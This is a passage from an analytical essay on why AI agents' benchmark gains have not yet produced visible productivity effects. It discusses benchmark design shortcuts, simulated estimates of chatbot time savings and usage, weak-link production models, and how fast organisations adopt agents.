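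Sun and colleagues' case is stronger over a period of several years. Developers work on what they can measure, so a good benchmark of legal work would probably lead to better legal agents. But Wang and colleagues warn on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that progress on a narrow slice of tasks may not become broad productivity gains. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose to 41.3% in 13 months, so agents can improve quickly at paid work outside programming. The freelance-market data end too early to show whether clients have responded.

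### Cheap tests and tidy tasks

Wang and colleagues blame the skew on "methodological convenience", since designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. Epoch AI's 2025 article *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* traces this preference to earlier researchers' low expectations. In 2016, language model researchers rarely thought of the models as doing economically useful tasks, so they may have deliberately built cheap, simple proxies for real work. AI then improved faster than they expected.

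Hong and colleagues add two reasons. Designers often calibrate a benchmark to show how much new models have improved on old ones, without checking how people would do on it. And developers sometimes train their models for the test, as a school might teach to the SAT.

Realistic benchmark tasks are expensive to produce. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost at least $566,000, assuming that five people reviewed each one for 109 minutes at their usual wages. The reviews alone would take about 12,000 hours of professional time. They generated their own questions for nearly the same occupations for under $1,000, but they accept that GDPval's are better. For example, a GDPval task might require a finished legal brief, while a cheaper one might require some legal research.

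Short tasks also save money, and many benchmarks consist of them. People take a median of about 112 seconds to complete OSWorld's desktop tasks. Epoch AI concludes that a model that saturates OSWorld can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source applications. That is useful, but it is much less than running an office requires. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 27% of tasks require only one skill.

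Agents do worse as the work gets messier and the judges get stricter, as we would expect if convenience is the problem. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and no model's work met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

Easy checking affects training as well as testing. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can score every attempt. Ho notes that nobody has a comparable way to score an essay, and that writing is a less lucrative market than coding. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents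 produced.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) accepts that models perform worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, but suggests that this "messiness tax" may be constant. If messy work always cut the length of task that an agent can handle to a tenth, and that length doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated for models released since 2023, agents would need 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months, to make up the difference. Real-world performance would trail the benchmarks by that amount of time but grow just as fast.

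Visual computer use fits this pattern. Ho cites METR's finding that time horizons there are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures but double at about the same rate, roughly twice a year. That puts visual computer use about three years behind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of task that AI completes there with 80% reliability with estimates derived from benchmarks. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October 2026, because the real figure grew more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If the gap had stayed at 33-fold, performance at OpenAI would trail the benchmarks by about 22 months, but a growing gap means the delay isn't fixed.

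Naam's estimates come from converting Epoch AI's capability index into hours, and METR has too few long tasks to check that conversion for the newest models. Part of the growing gap could come from an error in the conversion. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend. His data are evidence against a constant tax, but they don't rule it out.

### Do people use what agents can already do?

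Wan and colleagues argue that people use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Their evidence comes from EconEvals, a set of evaluations that includes a simulation of workers using a chatbot. For each task in O*NET, the simulation works like this:

1. A language model takes on the role of a worker, with a job title, an employer and some years of experience.
2. It describes the task and breaks it into steps, with an estimate of how many minutes each step takes.
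3. It sees a request that such a worker might send to a chatbot, along with the chatbot's response.
4. It estimates how many minutes a chatbot of that ability would save on each step.
5. Another pass removes steps that don't belong to the task, and the researchers calculate the total saving. They run the simulation three times and take the median.

One simulated computer programmer spends 45 minutes outlining an algorithm and listing its edge cases, and the chatbot saves 25 of those minutes. Discussing the design with colleagues takes 25 minutes, and the chatbot saves eight. Across all eight steps, including irrelevant ones that are later removed, the chatbot saves 115 of 290 minutes, or about 40%.

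Wan and colleagues estimate from a simulation that in 47% of occupations, chatbots could cut the time spent on at least half of the tasks by 25% or more. An older method, in which a model rates each task against a list of AI capabilities, puts the figure at 69% of occupations. The estimates differ because the older method leaves out details that the simulation includes. For example, the older method estimates that AI could save 80% to 100% of the time a restaurant host spends on taking reservations. The simulation puts the saving at no more than 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list.

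The researchers then compared these estimates with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks with substantial predicted savings, 5,681 (79%) had little or no recorded use. One of them is administering construction contracts as an architect, where a chatbot could summarise clauses and write up calls with the contractor.

If limited use is holding back AI's economic effects, wider use could raise output considerably without any improvement in the models. A worker who saves 25% of the time on a fifth of their work saves 5% overall, which is not far from the 3% that Danish chatbot users reported. The small overall savings that workers report could therefore reflect large savings on the tasks where they use AI.

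But these workers were simulated, so nobody timed them. One language model estimated how useful another's answers would be, and AI judges can overrate AI work, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did. The estimates may also allow too little time for checking, because a simulated architect faces no legal liability for missing a clause.

Wan and colleagues count a task as used only if it makes up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai. O*NET lists 18,796 tasks, so an even split of that traffic would give each task only 0.0053%. A task that few people do could easily fall below the threshold even if all of them used Claude for it. The 79% figure also gives a rare task the same weight as one that occupies a million people, so it doesn't measure the share of potential time savings that goes unrealized.

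Still, the simulation's predictions seem to be related to actual use. About 21% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings had recorded use, compared with roughly 5% of the rest.

Studying chatbots instead of agents probably leads us to underestimate both what AI can do and how much people use it. An agent with access to the restaurant's booking system could update the waiting list. Claude.ai traffic also leaves out much of the work that people give to agents elsewhere. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, privacy rules and proprietary systems were the biggest obstacles to larger savings in the simulation. A firm can give an agent access to its own proprietary systems, but privacy rules may still prevent it from sharing a client's medical records.

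### The tasks that are left

Suppose agents take over some of a worker's tasks completely, and the worker spends the freed time on producing more. If *s* is the share of working hours that the agents remove, output per hour rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*).

If agents remove 30% of the hours, output per hour rises to at most 1.43 times its previous level, because each unit of output still takes 70% of the time it used to. Time spent checking the agents' work lowers the gain.

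| Share of hours removed | Maximum output per hour (before = 1) | If checking takes a fifth of the time removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 |

Output per hour grows fastest as agents take over the last of the work. If they took over another tenth of the original hours each year, output per hour would rise by 11% in the first year and double in the ninth. Small effects today are therefore poor evidence that later effects will be small. The last column shows how much the gain depends on checking. If people have to spend a fifth of the saved time checking the agents' work, output per hour can never exceed five times its original level.

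Economists use "weak-link" models for production in which the least productive step limits the whole. In the best known, Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, the quality of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth succeeds half the time, the expected output is half of what it could be. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

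The limit is looser if a firm can do more of the cheap task and less of the expensive one. Suppose 60% of a firm's costs go to tasks that AI makes ten times cheaper. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, total costs fall to 46% of their old level (40% plus 6%), so each dollar buys about 2.2 times as much output. If the firm can shift towards the cheap tasks until they again take up 60% of its spending, each dollar buys 10^0.6, or about four, times as much output. A law firm might use cheap research to prepare cases more thoroughly and so need less time in court, but its lawyers would still have to appear.

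Ho expects bottlenecks like this in his own job at Epoch AI. He and his colleagues used to prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If an AI writes better ones, the hard part becomes understanding them and asking good follow-up questions. He thinks people often discover such bottlenecks only when they run into them, so forecasts that reduce a job to one or two tasks tend to predict automation too early.

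Software teams show the same pattern. Their output of code has grown a lot, but so has the time they spend on reviewing it.

Clients can sometimes avoid a weak link by redesigning the product. A shop owner who can't get a decent voiceover from an agent might settle for captions. Agents may also learn the remaining tasks, and many AI executives expect them to do so quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism because it assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will overcome any obstacle.

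The tasks that agents can't do don't limit productivity enough to explain why agents' effect on national productivity is still so hard to find. If remote-capable tasks take up 35% of working hours, agents that did all of them would raise output per hour to at most 1.54 times its current level. Over ten years, that would mean growth of 4.4% a year, almost twice the recent rate. The economy is far below this ceiling, so something else must be holding it back for now.

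### How fast can organisations change?

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They also ask how regulators could make these trials faster.

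Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that in safety-sensitive fields, AI use lags decades behind its invention. In slides for a talk about the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception to the general framework for a future break in the trend, for instance if AI systems began to improve themselves.

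If this view is right, AI models could saturate every benchmark next year with little economic effect that year, and AI's effects would keep growing for a long time even if the models stopped improving. The J-curve and the international survey in which most executives saw no effect from AI both fit this view well, but executives would have given the same survey answers if AI had little value.

The main reply is that agents can spread faster than earlier technologies. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to buy motors and often redesign its floor plan, while an office can start using an agent over its existing internet connection. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. The same newsletter gave an upper limit of nearly two billion agents that could soon exist, assuming cheap models, so a shortage of computing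 power need not hold back adoption.

Falling prices should help too. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly halved each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell.

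Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, or 10 cents. If the price halves but a newer model uses 20,000 tokens, the task still costs 10 cents. The buyer may get better work, but the task is no cheaper for a firm that found it too expensive last year, unless the firm can use a smaller model. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by 0.49 log points, even though the ranking of the models barely changes.

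The two sides are partly talking about different things. Near-daily use of AI can double while every firm keeps the same departments, approval rules and job descriptions. Kapoor and colleagues are mostly concerned with how long firms take to change these, which usage figures don't measure.

The speed also varies between fields. Microsoft's engineers merged more code within months of getting coding agents, and software teams already had automated tests and a routine for reviewing each other's changes. The freelance market also changed quickly, since a client who wants a text translated can try a chatbot without reorganising anything. These cases suggest that "decades" is too long an estimate for much office work. They also support the idea that organisations slow the economic effects, because the effects came early where there was the least to reorganise.

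### Which explanations compete, and which add up?

A rough formula shows how the explanations fit together:

share of all working hours saved = share of hours that agents could attempt × share of that work they do acceptably × share of the acceptable work for which people use them × share of time saved when they do.

This example uses 35% for the first factor, the share of tasks that could be done remotely. It assumes that agents do half of that work acceptably (an invented figure), that people use them for 20% of the work they do acceptably, as in the Claude data, and that each use saves 40% of the time, as for the simulated programmer. Multiplying the four factors gives a rise in output per hour of about 1.4%. Spread over a few years, that rise would be very hard to see in national statistics, although no single factor is below 20%.

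Several explanations can therefore be true at once, and their effects multiply. Undone tasks limit the first factor, so the saving cannot exceed 35% whatever the other three factors are. The wrong-work and easy-checking explanations are related, because benchmark designers who want easy checking will choose programming over management. Slow organisations are one reason for low use, so those two explanations are also compatible.

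Problems with the tests and low use are competing explanations for the gap. If agents did only 25% of the work acceptably and people used them for 40% of it, the total would still be 1.4%. The national figures would look the same, but the remedy would be different. An architect may leave contract summaries to a junior colleague because the chatbot writes bad ones, or because nobody in the office has tried it. Wan and colleagues' simulation supports the second reason, but the Remote Labor Index judge's mistakes suggest that the first may be more common than a simulation indicates.

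The sharpest disagreement is about how soon economic effects will follow benchmark scores. According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), both *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and the "normal technology" view predict that existing benchmarks will saturate by about 2028. Both also accept that high scores don't amount to automating real work. If the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work stays constant and firms adopt agents quickly, economic effects could follow the scores within two or three years. If the gap keeps growing, or if most firms change as slowly as hospitals do, the delay could be several times as long.
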